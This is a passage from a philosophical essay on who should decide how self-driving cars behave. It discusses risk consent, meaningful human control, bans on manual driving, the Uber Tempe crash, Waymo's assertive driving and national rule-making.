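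In October 2025 Tesla introduced a driving profile called Mad Max, which it said drove faster and changed lanes more often than Hurry, the next most aggressive profile. Drivers soon reported cars exceeding speed limits and rolling through stop signs. NHTSA said that it was gathering more information from Tesla, and that the human behind the wheel was fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic laws.

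That statement is correct about a supervised system, and the driver can choose Chill instead of Mad Max. But she cannot tell from the name Mad Max how much closer the car will follow others or how much more often it will crash. Tesla decides those things and can change them in an update. So she can be legally responsible for a driving style that she selected by name but Tesla designed.

The profile's danger is harder to measure. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after receiving 58 reports of traffic violations with Full Self-Driving in use, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The investigation continued into 2026. Those figures cover the whole system and predate Mad Max, so they can't be used to judge the profile. A regulator would need crashes per mile for each profile on similar roads, adjusted for differences between drivers. People who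 choose Mad Max may take more risks, or they may watch the road more closely because the car makes them nervous.

Tesla could publish the average speed, following distance and crash rate of each profile. Drivers would then know what they were choosing, and a regulator could set limits using the same measures. A rule that no profile may exceed the speed limit is easier to write than one about following distance, because the safe distance depends on speed and weather.

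### Asking the car to hurry

A passenger may soon be able to change how her car drives by talking to it. Engineers at Purdue University tested a system called Talk2Drive on a real car. It uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to turn spoken requests into driving commands. It can respond to a direct request to go faster, or to a passenger who only says she is in a hurry. It also stores each passenger's past preferences.

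Speech makes the control easier to use, especially for someone who can't see a screen or doesn't know what "assertive" means, but it also makes the choice less clear. A knob set to 0.6 has a definite meaning, whereas "I'm late" could mean that the car should take the motorway, accelerate harder at green lights or leave cyclists less room. The passenger may want the first and be horrified by the last. The designer has to decide which of these changes a spoken request can make. The car could change its route immediately, since the passenger is asking for a different journey, but it should still leave cyclists five feet of room, however late she is.

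## What does respect for human agency require beyond a setting in the car?

A dial or a voice command gives a passenger some control over how one car drives, but it does nothing for the pedestrian in front of the car or for someone who can't get a ride at all. In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) treat control over driving as only one of three dimensions of autonomy. They use "autonomy" much as other philosophers use "agency". They take the three dimensions from a 2020 report on automated vehicles by fourteen experts appointed by the European Commission.

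### Driving, getting about and having a say

One dimension of human agency is making driving decisions, such as when to overtake and how much room to leave a cyclist. Santoni de Sio and Fossa point out that people express values such as care and respect for others in how they drive. A speed control that a driver could not override in an emergency would prevent her from making a moral decision. Another dimension is the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, which includes getting to work, seeing a doctor and choosing where to live. The last is the capacity and opportunity to influence transport policy.

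Three residents of an invented city show how these can conflict. Joan is blind and wants to visit her sister without asking anyone for a lift. Viktor loves driving and takes the long way home because of its bends. Lucy has no car and walks to work.

| Policy | Joan | Viktor | Lucy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every car needs a licensed driver who is ready to take over | Cannot travel alone | Keeps control of his car | Depends on each driver's attention |
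| Driverless and human-driven cars share every street | Can travel alone | Keeps control of his car | Meets cars that she had no part in approving |
| Only driverless cars may enter the city centre | Can travel alone | Must hand over to the software or stay out | Safer if the cars stop for her, less free if the city fences her off from them |

Automation can increase a person's autonomy, as full automation does for Joan. A car that shares control with a human is no use to her, because people who cannot drive are also poorly suited to supervising the software. Viktor would like software that helps him but leaves the decisions to him. Letting both kinds of car use every street suits them both, but Lucy then has to deal with two kinds of driver.

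Santoni de Sio and Fossa hope that better designs will ease such conflicts and think politics is probably the best place to settle those that remain. They cite the social scientist David Collingridge's example of planners who asked citizens where a new road should go but not whether they needed one. If the city asks Lucy only which streets driverless cars should use, it has already made the most important decision without her. She might have said that door-to-door minibuses would help Joan just as much.

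A vote would give all three a say, but blind people are a small minority and could lose every time. Santoni de Sio and Fossa want developers to consider a wide range of people from the early stages, partly because experts lack some of the knowledge they need. An engineer may be satisfied with a car that stops 40 yards from Joan's door until she tells him she can't find it.

### Risk without consent

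Joan accepts some risk when she gets into a driverless car, but Lucy, who is only crossing the road, has not accepted any. A right to veto every risk would give Lucy too much power, because she could also stop people from driving and stop her neighbour from frying food, which might set fire to the building. But if she had no right against risk at all, a company could endanger her life whenever other people stood to gain enough.

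The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes a position in between. He holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which stands unless something overrides it. An equitable system of risk-taking can override this right if the system benefits the person at risk, but a large benefit to other people is not enough.

Ordinary traffic may pass this test for most people. Lucy puts up with cars, and in return she gets ambulances, buses and deliveries. But traffic passes less clearly for her than for Viktor, because he gets more from the roads and creates more of the danger.

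Road trials are harder to justify. A trial endangers people now to make cars safer later, and the people who benefit may not be those who bore the risk. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses the best-known death in such a trial. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was operating with a test driver on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian.

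Suppose a trial of driverless cars adds one in 100,000 to Lucy's risk of serious injury. If the trial succeeds, the cars will lower her risk by one in 50,000 a year. With an even chance of success, her expected reduction in risk is one in 100,000 a year, which offsets the risk from the trial after one year of living with the new cars. With a 10% chance, this takes five years. If the company tests its cars in her neighbourhood and launches them only in richer ones, she never benefits, however many lives they save elsewhere. A cost-benefit analysis could justify that trial, but Hansson's principle seems to forbid it.

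The company could reply that the relevant system is technological progress as a whole, from which Lucy has gained a great deal. Defining the system that broadly would excuse almost any trial, while limiting it to one week's testing on one street would rule out nearly all of them. Hansson's principle needs a boundary between these extremes, and a natural one is the whole programme of testing and using the cars in a city. A company could then meet the principle by spreading its tests across districts and committing to serve the districts where it tests.

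Lucy also has reason to distrust the figures. Hansson (2004) notes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that experts make mistakes, and that for everyone else the possibility of a mistake may be a dominant part of the risk. Lucy can doubt an estimate of one in 100,000 without being irrational, particularly before a trial, when the company has little experience to base it on.

Even afterwards, Lucy may be unable to tell whether the new software harmed her. Hansson imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 of them fall ill instead of 10, but nobody can identify the extra five. If an update raised pedestrian injuries in Lucy's city from 10 a year to 15, and Lucy was among the injured, she would know which car hit her but not whether it would have hit her with the old software. A rise of that size in a single year could also be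 chance. A right to compensation would therefore be a poor substitute for a say in the update beforehand.

### One driver for a whole fleet

A company can point out that nobody asked Lucy about human drivers either, though every teenager who passes a driving test puts her at risk. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) acknowledge that the law tolerates much more risk to third parties than it has to, since a legislature could enforce a lower speed limit. If driverless cars are safer than the cars they replace, Lucy is better off, and it would be strange for her to insist on a veto over them.

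So a lack of individual consent isn't enough to condemn driverless cars. But a fleet's risk can differ from the combined risk of many separate drivers even when the average is the same. Sparrow and Howard observe that all vehicles running the same software "will effectively have the same driver."

If 10,000 human drivers each have a one-in-10,000 chance of injuring a pedestrian in a given year, together they injure about one pedestrian a year. Suppose a company replaces them with 10,000 driverless cars that injure no one in most years, but about once a century a faulty update injures 100 people before the company withdraws it. The average is still one injury a year. Some people would prefer the driverless cars and some the human drivers, but the switch would change the pattern of risk that Lucy has been living with.

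The company is also much easier to hold to an agreement. Nobody could consult Lucy about each of 10,000 drivers, but a company can publish a planned change, hear objections and then alter every car at once. It has less excuse for not asking the public, though this leaves open which public it should ask. Human drivers also face some of the danger they create, whereas the executive who approves an update may live in another country and face none of it.

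### Meaningful human control

Asking people what they want is of little use if the cars then do something else. The idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, is meant to prevent this. Its supporters think such control requires more than a person sitting at a screen. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that operators often have too little time and information, and that people tend to accept whatever an automated system proposes.

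*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. One, called "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on them. The paper describes image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had only learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. A car could fail similarly if it had learned to stop for crossings rather than for people. It would do well in tests at crossings but fail to stop when Lucy crossed somewhere else.

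"Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. She must also understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. One of the military examples given for tracing is easy to adapt to robotaxis. A company's programmers know that its cars drive poorly in fog, but they think that deciding when to run the cars is someone else's job. The operations staff accept that the job is theirs, but they believe the cars can handle fog. Each group meets only one of the two conditions, so nobody keeps the cars off the road.

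Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition therefore requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just someone to blame for it. Kozlovski makes the same point about Herzberg's death, after which it was unclear whether responsibility lay with the designers, the engineers, the test driver, the legislators who had allowed the car on the road or Uber. Arbitrarily naming the test driver as responsible would not have satisfied the condition, because the driver would also have needed proper training and a system that made it feasible to act on that responsibility.

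Kozlovski also distinguishes accountability, which makes someone a fair target of blame, from answerability, which means being in a position to explain and justify a decision. Answerability is probably more useful to Lucy. If an engineer has to explain why the cars approach her crossing at 25 miles per hour, Lucy can argue for 20 before anyone gets hurt.

But neither condition gives Lucy any influence over the decision. Tracking requires the system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes it as responsiveness to the reasons of the system's "designated controller(s)", and she is not one of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. A company that deliberately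 made its cars squeeze past cyclists to save time could also satisfy both conditions, as long as someone there understood the software and accepted responsibility for it.

For driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the car should always obey the traffic rules society sets through its public authorities, and sometimes also follow unwritten conventions that reflect road users' interests. This gives Lucy some protection, but that protection comes from the authority that makes the rules. Kozlovski adds that even the right reasons may not favour a single answer, so, as with Rawls's public reason, someone may still have to choose between four feet and five.

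Keeping self-driving cars under human control can even reduce a pedestrian's freedom. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a car unable to deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if the road layout kept it away from them. If a barrier built for this purpose blocked Lucy's route to work, the city would have gained control of the cars by restricting where she could walk.

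### Banning human drivers

If software becomes safer than people, Viktor puts Lucy at avoidable risk by driving himself. Sparrow and Howard argue that it should then be illegal for him to drive. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others without consent. Support for drink-driving laws suggests that the public resents risks that transport and convenience do not require. Once a car can drive itself more safely, anyone who takes the wheel adds a risk of that kind and becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion, and adds that a ban on selling ordinary cars would be justified some time after self-driving ones become available at a comparable price.

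Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to create pressure for a ban on manual driving. A person injured by a human driver could argue that the driver was negligent to take the wheel of a car that could have driven itself, or that the manufacturer should not have offered manual driving as an option. They doubt that any government could outlaw all manual driving at once, since the average American car was then more than 11 years old. More plausibly, a law would ban manual controls in new cars, or forbid people to drive a car on public roads if it could drive itself.

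The case for banning human driving depends on which drivers the software is safer than. A small number of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, so software could be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. If Viktor is careful, banning him from driving at that point could make the roads more dangerous. Sparrow and Howard think governments should judge by total lives saved, and they expect software to become safer than even the best drivers soon after it passes the average. Until it does, a stricter driving test would fit their argument better than banning everyone from driving.

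*Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive* (2022), published in *Philosophy and Technology*, opposes a ban on human driving even when the software is safer. It relies on John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, which it takes to mean that the state may restrict an activity only if the activity violates other people's rights. The paper grants that Viktor's driving creates an unnecessary risk, because he could avoid it and still get the benefits of the trip. But someone who runs on the pavement instead of a treadmill also creates an unnecessary risk, because she might knock a person down, and she violates nobody's rights. The paper concludes that people have a right only against *significant* unnecessary risks.

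The paper then compares two drives. Let *X* be the risk to others when Viktor drives himself, and *Y* the smaller risk when software drives the same route. He adds a risk of *X* if he goes for a drive instead of watching television, but only *X* − *Y* if he drives himself to work instead of letting the software do it. The paper argues that Viktor violates nobody's rights by going for a drive, so he cannot violate them by driving himself to work either.

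The paper is right that the risk on a single trip is small, but its argument depends heavily on looking at one trip at a time. It cites 32,675 road deaths in the United States in 2014, over 3,026 billion miles. It gives the rate as one death per 1.08 million miles, but the figures work out at one per 93 million, which helps its case. On a ten-mile trip, the risk of a death is about one in nine million. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, and the risk rises to about one in 150. Some of those deaths would be the driver's own, so the risk to others is lower, but it no longer looks trivial. A ban would apply to the habit of driving rather than a single trip, and the paper doesn't say how large a risk must be to count as significant.

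Its treatment of existing traffic law is also too quick. It accepts speed limits and compulsory indicator lights because, it argues, speeding and hand signals add much more risk than choosing to drive oneself. That is plausible for its example of driving at 150 miles per hour, but a driver who does 33 in a 30 zone adds very little risk on any one trip, and few people think the state wrongs him by fining him. As with left turns, a legislature can reasonably respond to the total risk from all such trips.

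Hansson's account also counts against Viktor's driving. Lucy once had to put up with human drivers to get her deliveries and buses. If driverless vehicles provide these more safely, his driving is no longer part of a system that works to her advantage.

Still, Sparrow and Howard understate Viktor's loss. They recognise that some people exercise agency and express their personality through driving, but their case for a ban counts only transport and convenience as benefits of motoring. They consider the objection that governments have not made speed limiters compulsory, although limiters would also save many lives. They reply that a limiter takes something away from the driver, while automation frees people from having to drive. For Viktor, automation takes away much more than a limiter would. Santoni de Sio and Fossa, writing after the 2022 paper, count manual driving as a source of well-being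 for those who value it, and add that others may prefer it because they distrust the technology or fear for their privacy.

A legislature could give weight to both sides by closing busy city streets to human drivers and letting them keep driving on mountain roads, where they endanger fewer people. It should also make sure that people can afford the alternative. Otherwise a ban would leave someone with an old car and little money as dependent on lifts as Joan used to be.

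A ban also might not leave Lucy free to walk where she likes. Sparrow and Howard foresee that pedestrians will learn to step out in front of driverless cars, confident that the cars will stop. They doubt that a society could justify telling people who cross in the wrong place to expect a car to hit them. A city might instead put up fences to keep pedestrians from stopping traffic.

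## May the companies that build the cars decide?

Until legislatures ban human drivers or cities separate pedestrians from traffic, the companies that build driverless cars will make most of the choices about how the cars behave. There is a serious case for leaving those choices to the companies.

### The case for company discretion

Suppose a pedestrian has just walked past the front of a waiting car but has not yet reached the kerb. The car can set off at once or wait a few seconds. The company's engineers can find out how often pedestrians turn back, how quickly the car would stop if one did, and how much traffic builds up behind the car while it waits, none of which a legislator knows. Driving software involves many such choices, and updates keep changing them. By the time a statute set the waiting time, better sensors might have made the figure pointless, and a time that suits one company's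 cars might be dangerous for another's.

Customers and courts also put pressure on the company. A passenger who thinks its cars drive recklessly can book a ride with a competitor. If the company has to pay for the injuries it causes, it has a financial reason to prevent any injury that would cost more to compensate. For example, if waiting for the pedestrian loses the company $1 million in rides but saves it $3 million in damages, it will make its cars wait even if no official requires it.

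Detailed supervision could also lead to more deaths by slowing the company down. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes a trauma doctor named Slotkin, who compares the cars to a drug that works so well in a trial that continuing to give anyone the placebo would be unethical.

Finally, the company can deny that it claims any authority. Human drivers decide for themselves which gaps in traffic to take, and a bus company sets its timetable without holding a vote. On this view, people and firms may do what the law allows, and a pedestrian who wants the cars to wait longer can campaign to change the law.

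### What the case leaves out

Slotkin's comparison helps the companies less than it seems to. Patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part, and an independent committee usually advises on whether to stop the trial early, because the manufacturer has too much at stake to judge its own results.

Competition between carmakers protects passengers but may make things worse for everyone else. If passengers like quick trips, a company wins customers by having its cars set off before a crossing pedestrian reaches the kerb. The pedestrian isn't a customer, so she can't respond by switching to another company.

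Liability helps her more, but only after a crash, and even then she may be unable to prove that a slightly riskier update caused her injury. Where courts base damages partly on lost earnings, injuring a surgeon also costs a company more than injuring a retired cleaner. Software that minimised the company's payments would therefore drive more carefully outside a hospital than outside a retirement home.

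Expertise is not enough under Raz's test either, because a company can learn from its data how many pedestrians a shorter wait would injure, but not how much risk pedestrians should bear to save passengers time.

The claim that the company is only using its freedom is harder to answer, since it is convincing when a choice affects only customers, or when lawmakers have considered a risk and deliberately left companies a range of options. But lawmakers who have never heard of a setting have not approved it, and the freedom to run a business does not entitle a company to impose any risk that lawmakers failed to foresee.

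### Mercedes and the person in the car

In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager responsible for driver assistance and active safety, told *Car and Driver* that a self-driving car in a crash dilemma should "save the one in the car." *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) quotes his reason, which was that if all you know for sure is that you can prevent one death, preventing it is your first priority.

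Von Hugo's argument is partly about engineering. A carmaker can predict what will happen to a belted passenger inside a steel frame better than what will happen to people outside after a swerve. But the argument puts great weight on certainty. Suppose a car can either save its passenger for certain or give each of two pedestrians a 90% chance of survival, and that anyone it does not try to save will die. The first choice saves one life and the second saves 1.8 on average. Von Hugo's principle favours the passenger, and crash tests cannot show whether that is right.

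Naumov and Yew treat the principle as a limit on what a car may do: it may not choose an action that is certain to kill more of its own occupants than is unavoidable. In their example, four pedestrians are stranded on a highway and a Mercedes cannot stop in time. The limit forbids the Mercedes to pull right into a bus, which would certainly kill the car's own passengers. It may still pull left, where it might collide with another car. The limit therefore forbids certain deaths but allows probable ones, although nearly all real driving involves probabilities. It is unclear whether the limit applies to each car separately or to all Mercedes cars together. If it applied to them together, they might sacrifice a passenger in one car to save two in another. Naumov and Yew think von Hugo meant each car separately.

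Mercedes-Benz later retracted the policy, saying that German law does not permit a decision in favour of one person and against another. Von Hugo had spoken publicly about future cars, so anyone who read the interview could object to the trade-off before it endangered them. But readers had no formal means of stopping the company, and it cited the law as its reason for retreating. The original policy might well have attracted customers, since the surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people would rather buy a car that protects its passengers.

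The retraction does little to settle everyday trade-offs, such as how much room the car leaves a cyclist.

### One second in Tempe

The public learned of Uber's decision only after it had contributed to a death. At about 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was approaching at about 45 mph with one employee, the operator, in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the fatal crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

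| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round it |
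| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road.

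Uber had deliberately built in the delay, which it called "action suppression". When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert her when the second began. If hard braking could still prevent a crash afterwards, the car would brake hard. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

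A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that Uber's limit on how quickly the braking could build up mattered at least as much as the delay. The car covered about 73 feet in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had braked at its permitted maximum over that whole distance, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. With the limit on build-up, it would still have been doing 30 to 35 mph. Uber later made the limit four times as high, which would have brought the speed down to the low 20s.

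Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason, which the preliminary report called "erratic vehicle behavior" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2018). The concern was reasonable, since braking hard for a plastic bag makes rear-end collisions more likely, and other vehicles had hit Uber's test cars from behind in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode.

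Suppose, with invented figures, that the software raises 500 false alarms for every real emergency, and that braking hard on a false alarm injures someone in the car behind once in 1,000 times. Braking immediately then causes an average of half an injury, typically a sore neck, per real emergency. If waiting one second causes an avoidable death in one of every five real emergencies, Uber has to compare half an injury with a fifth of a death. Its engineers could estimate all of those rates, but they could not use their expertise to work out how many sore necks are as bad as a death. Most people would still find this particular comparison easy.

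Volvo's own emergency braking was off for different reasons. Both companies said that the Volvo system's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands from the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo to settle which system had priority, and removed the delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't rule out a false-alarm problem at 45 mph.

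The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction by her phone. She had been streaming a television show, and the NTSB thought she could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force if she had been watching the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Its driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The argument that a company may decide because it has the expertise is weak when the company has not hired the relevant experts.

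Uber's engineers knew about the delay. Volvo knew that its braking would switch off, because it had made this possible. Operators learned about the system's limitations in training, where they practised with dummies that stepped out away from crosswalks. On the road, they routinely met real people doing the same. Arizona had no application process that would have required Uber to explain any of this. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in the test cars four months earlier, so customers could not object by refusing to ride. Herzberg had no way to learn of the trade-off or contest it.

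### Waymo becomes assertive

For years Waymo's cars were known for overly polite driving. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports that observers had begun to notice a change by June 2025. A car might start rolling when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as human drivers do, although this is technically illegal. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, said that engineers had been testing such behaviour to make trips less frustrating. He also argued that assertive driving is safer because other people can predict what the car will do.

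Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, interviewed another product director, Chris Ludwick. He said that Waymo had to make its cars "confidently assertive" to expand the service in San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, if a delivery truck blocks the lane, a Waymo will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would.

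Ludwick has a point about the truck, since a stuck robotaxi delays everyone behind it. But the benefits and risks do not always fall on the same people. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck, but now finds them as good as an Uber driver. Marc Schreiber was still in a crosswalk when a Waymo he had just passed in front of began to accelerate. He preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly. Pedestrians also had complaints before the change was reported. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a journalist who recorded more than a dozen cases of Waymos failing to yield when he tried to cross.

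Waymo provides over half a million rides a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). If each ride includes two waits at crosswalks, and setting off early saves three seconds per wait but injures a pedestrian once in every 50 million crossings, the cars would save about 43,000 hours and cause about one extra injury a year. Those assumptions are invented, but Waymo's engineers could replace them with real figures. Passengers and the drivers behind them would save time, while people like Schreiber would bear the risk.

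Waymo defends its driving by pointing to its impressive overall record. It told Bindley that it had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) includes its claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. An independent analysis of federal data in Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) shows that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars.

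None of these figures isolates the effect of assertive driving. A 91% reduction means 9 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 100. If a new driving style doubled the number to 18, the company could still advertise an 82% reduction. To judge the change, a regulator would need counts of pedestrian injuries and near misses on the same streets before and after it. Even a car that is much safer than a human driver can take risks that its passengers' convenience does not justify.

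The same problem arises with Waymo's defence of a crash in Santa Monica. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. These figures are good evidence that the car braked fast, but they don't show whether 17 mph was the right speed beside a school at that hour. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones.

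Waymo's clearest refusal of an objection came in November 2025, when the school district in Austin, Texas, asked it to stop operating there while children were boarding and leaving school buses, because its cars kept illegally passing stopped buses. The company refused, according to a district statement reported by CBS News. Waymo had already updated the software, and it issued a recall in December, but the violations continued. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that in one violation, the car stopped and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had its signals on, and the worker wrongly answered no. It adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

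In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents came after the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Although the violations may have nothing to do with assertive driving, they show that the district could document the danger and ask for a pause but could not make Waymo agree to one.

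On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", after three drove into a construction zone and another tried to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway service in its other markets. In June, it had recalled nearly 3,900 cars over similar incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In the recall filing, quoted by Freedom Bunker, Waymo gave "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" as one possible cause. If that was the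 cause, the software had ranked one danger above another, and construction workers were exposed to the result without knowing about the ranking.

Waymo's managers knew about the move to assertive driving from the start. Pedestrians learned of it from newspapers or from how the cars drove, and could complain to a reporter or an official.

### What developers say

For *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (2021), Tennant and Stilgoe interviewed about 50 people between 2019 and 2021. Sixteen developed self-driving systems at technology companies, eleven were academic technologists and six worked for carmakers. The rest included other researchers and policymakers. Because the interviews were anonymous, people could admit to doubts that their employers' publicity left out.

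Few of the developers sounded eager to make such decisions. When Tennant and Stilgoe asked one engineer how safe is safe enough, he replied, "I'm throwing the ball over to you." He treated it as a question about public opinion, which social scientists could presumably measure. Developers typically saw public opinion, law and regulation as barriers to getting the cars on the road. One called society "the biggest barrier", and another suspected regulators of wanting to regulate mainly to make themselves important.

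Engineers who say the question isn't theirs to decide can still answer it in the code they write. The interviewees described software that predicts what people will do and uses penalties and rewards to balance safety against efficiency. Someone has to set those penalties, and outsiders may find it hard to learn who did, or how. One developer said that details of the conditions in which the company's cars could drive were "a bit proprietary", and another thought outsiders shouldn't care how he had built the system, as long as tests validated its performance. A safety engineer disagreed, arguing that a company can't put a car on the road and then blame a neural network it doesn't understand.

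Some interviewees would rather change how pedestrians behave. One researcher said his job would be much easier if people agreed to use crosswalks, and another wanted the cars confined to places where pedestrians are not allowed. A few had thought carefully about what society might have to give up, and a policy lead at a large carmaker expected a change in the "social contract" over who is responsible for safety. These interviews predate Waymo's expansion and do not represent the whole industry, but they suggest that many developers see the public's role as accepting the cars once they work, which is a much smaller role than deciding how the cars should treat people.

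### Making company decisions more democratic

In *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, Ferdman and Ratti (2024) want engineering courses to treat the cars' behaviour as a political question, as Himmelreich does, and not only as one of personal morality. But better-taught engineers would still be making the decisions. Regulation, participation by the people affected, and public deliberation could give other people a share in those decisions.

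An advantage of regulation is that it binds the company. The freeway ban applied whether or not Waymo agreed. But it came only after repeated incidents, because a regulator can't restrict a risk it doesn't know about. After Herzberg's death, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts review each application. It also asked NHTSA to make companies' voluntary safety reports compulsory and to evaluate them. Under such a system, Uber might have had to justify its one-second delay in advance.

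The objection that law lags behind software applies most strongly to rules about code. An agency could instead require that no car set off until a pedestrian is a certain distance away, and let each company work out how to comply. The rule would still apply if companies changed their sensors. Choosing the distance would still mean judging whose time and safety matter more, so the agency would need a mandate to choose it, and expert reviewers would not give it one.

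Participation can bring in knowledge that both the company and the regulator lack. The Austin school district knew when children boarded its buses, and its bus cameras recorded the violations. But it could only ask Waymo to stop. A city or state could strengthen such requests by requiring a company either to comply or to publish its reasons for refusing and let an official decide. An absolute veto would go too far, since a blind resident may need a driverless car to get to work when children are going to school.

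Choosing the participants is also difficult. If the company selects them, it can pick people who already like the cars. Even a fair-minded city would tend to invite organised groups, such as cyclists' clubs and parents' associations. Herzberg, who had no home address according to the fire department's records, would probably have had no one to speak for her.

Public deliberation could include people outside organised groups. A city might choose 50 residents at random and pay them to spend several weekends considering how its robotaxis should behave at crosswalks. They could question Waymo's product managers about blocked traffic, see the injury estimates, and hear from people the cars had frightened. This would give the engineer who threw the ball back a better answer than an opinion poll would, because the residents would have heard the case against their first reactions. The panel couldn't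 review every update, but it could say how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury to a pedestrian, and engineers could apply that answer to many settings.

A company might welcome a panel of residents only as market research, asking them how to make people comfortable with assertive cars. The residents need to be able to recommend that the cars go back to waiting, and someone has to be obliged to respond. If Waymo were free to ignore that recommendation, Schreiber would be no safer in the crosswalk than before. A state agency with the necessary power could make the recommendation a condition of Waymo's permit.

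## What have national governments decided, and by what procedure?

A residents' panel needs someone with public power to adopt its advice. Governments in Europe have begun using their power to set rules for self-driving cars. Germany's transport minister asked an ethics commission for principles, and parliament later turned some of them into law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote technical rules under a power that EU legislators had given it. In Britain, Parliament passed a general safety standard and told a minister to work out the details. The answers to the four questions about legitimate authority (who decided, by what mandate, with what reasons, and how people can contest the decision) differ considerably across the three places.

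### Germany's ethics commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people to develop ethical guidelines for automated driving. The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) lists the chair as Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other members included professors of law and philosophy, an auxiliary bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC, the chairman of a federation of consumer organisations, a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research and development. The list includes no representative of a pedestrians' or cyclists' organisation. The commission met five times in full session, heard outside experts and took test drives in manufacturers' experimental cars. In June 2017 it published 20 rules.

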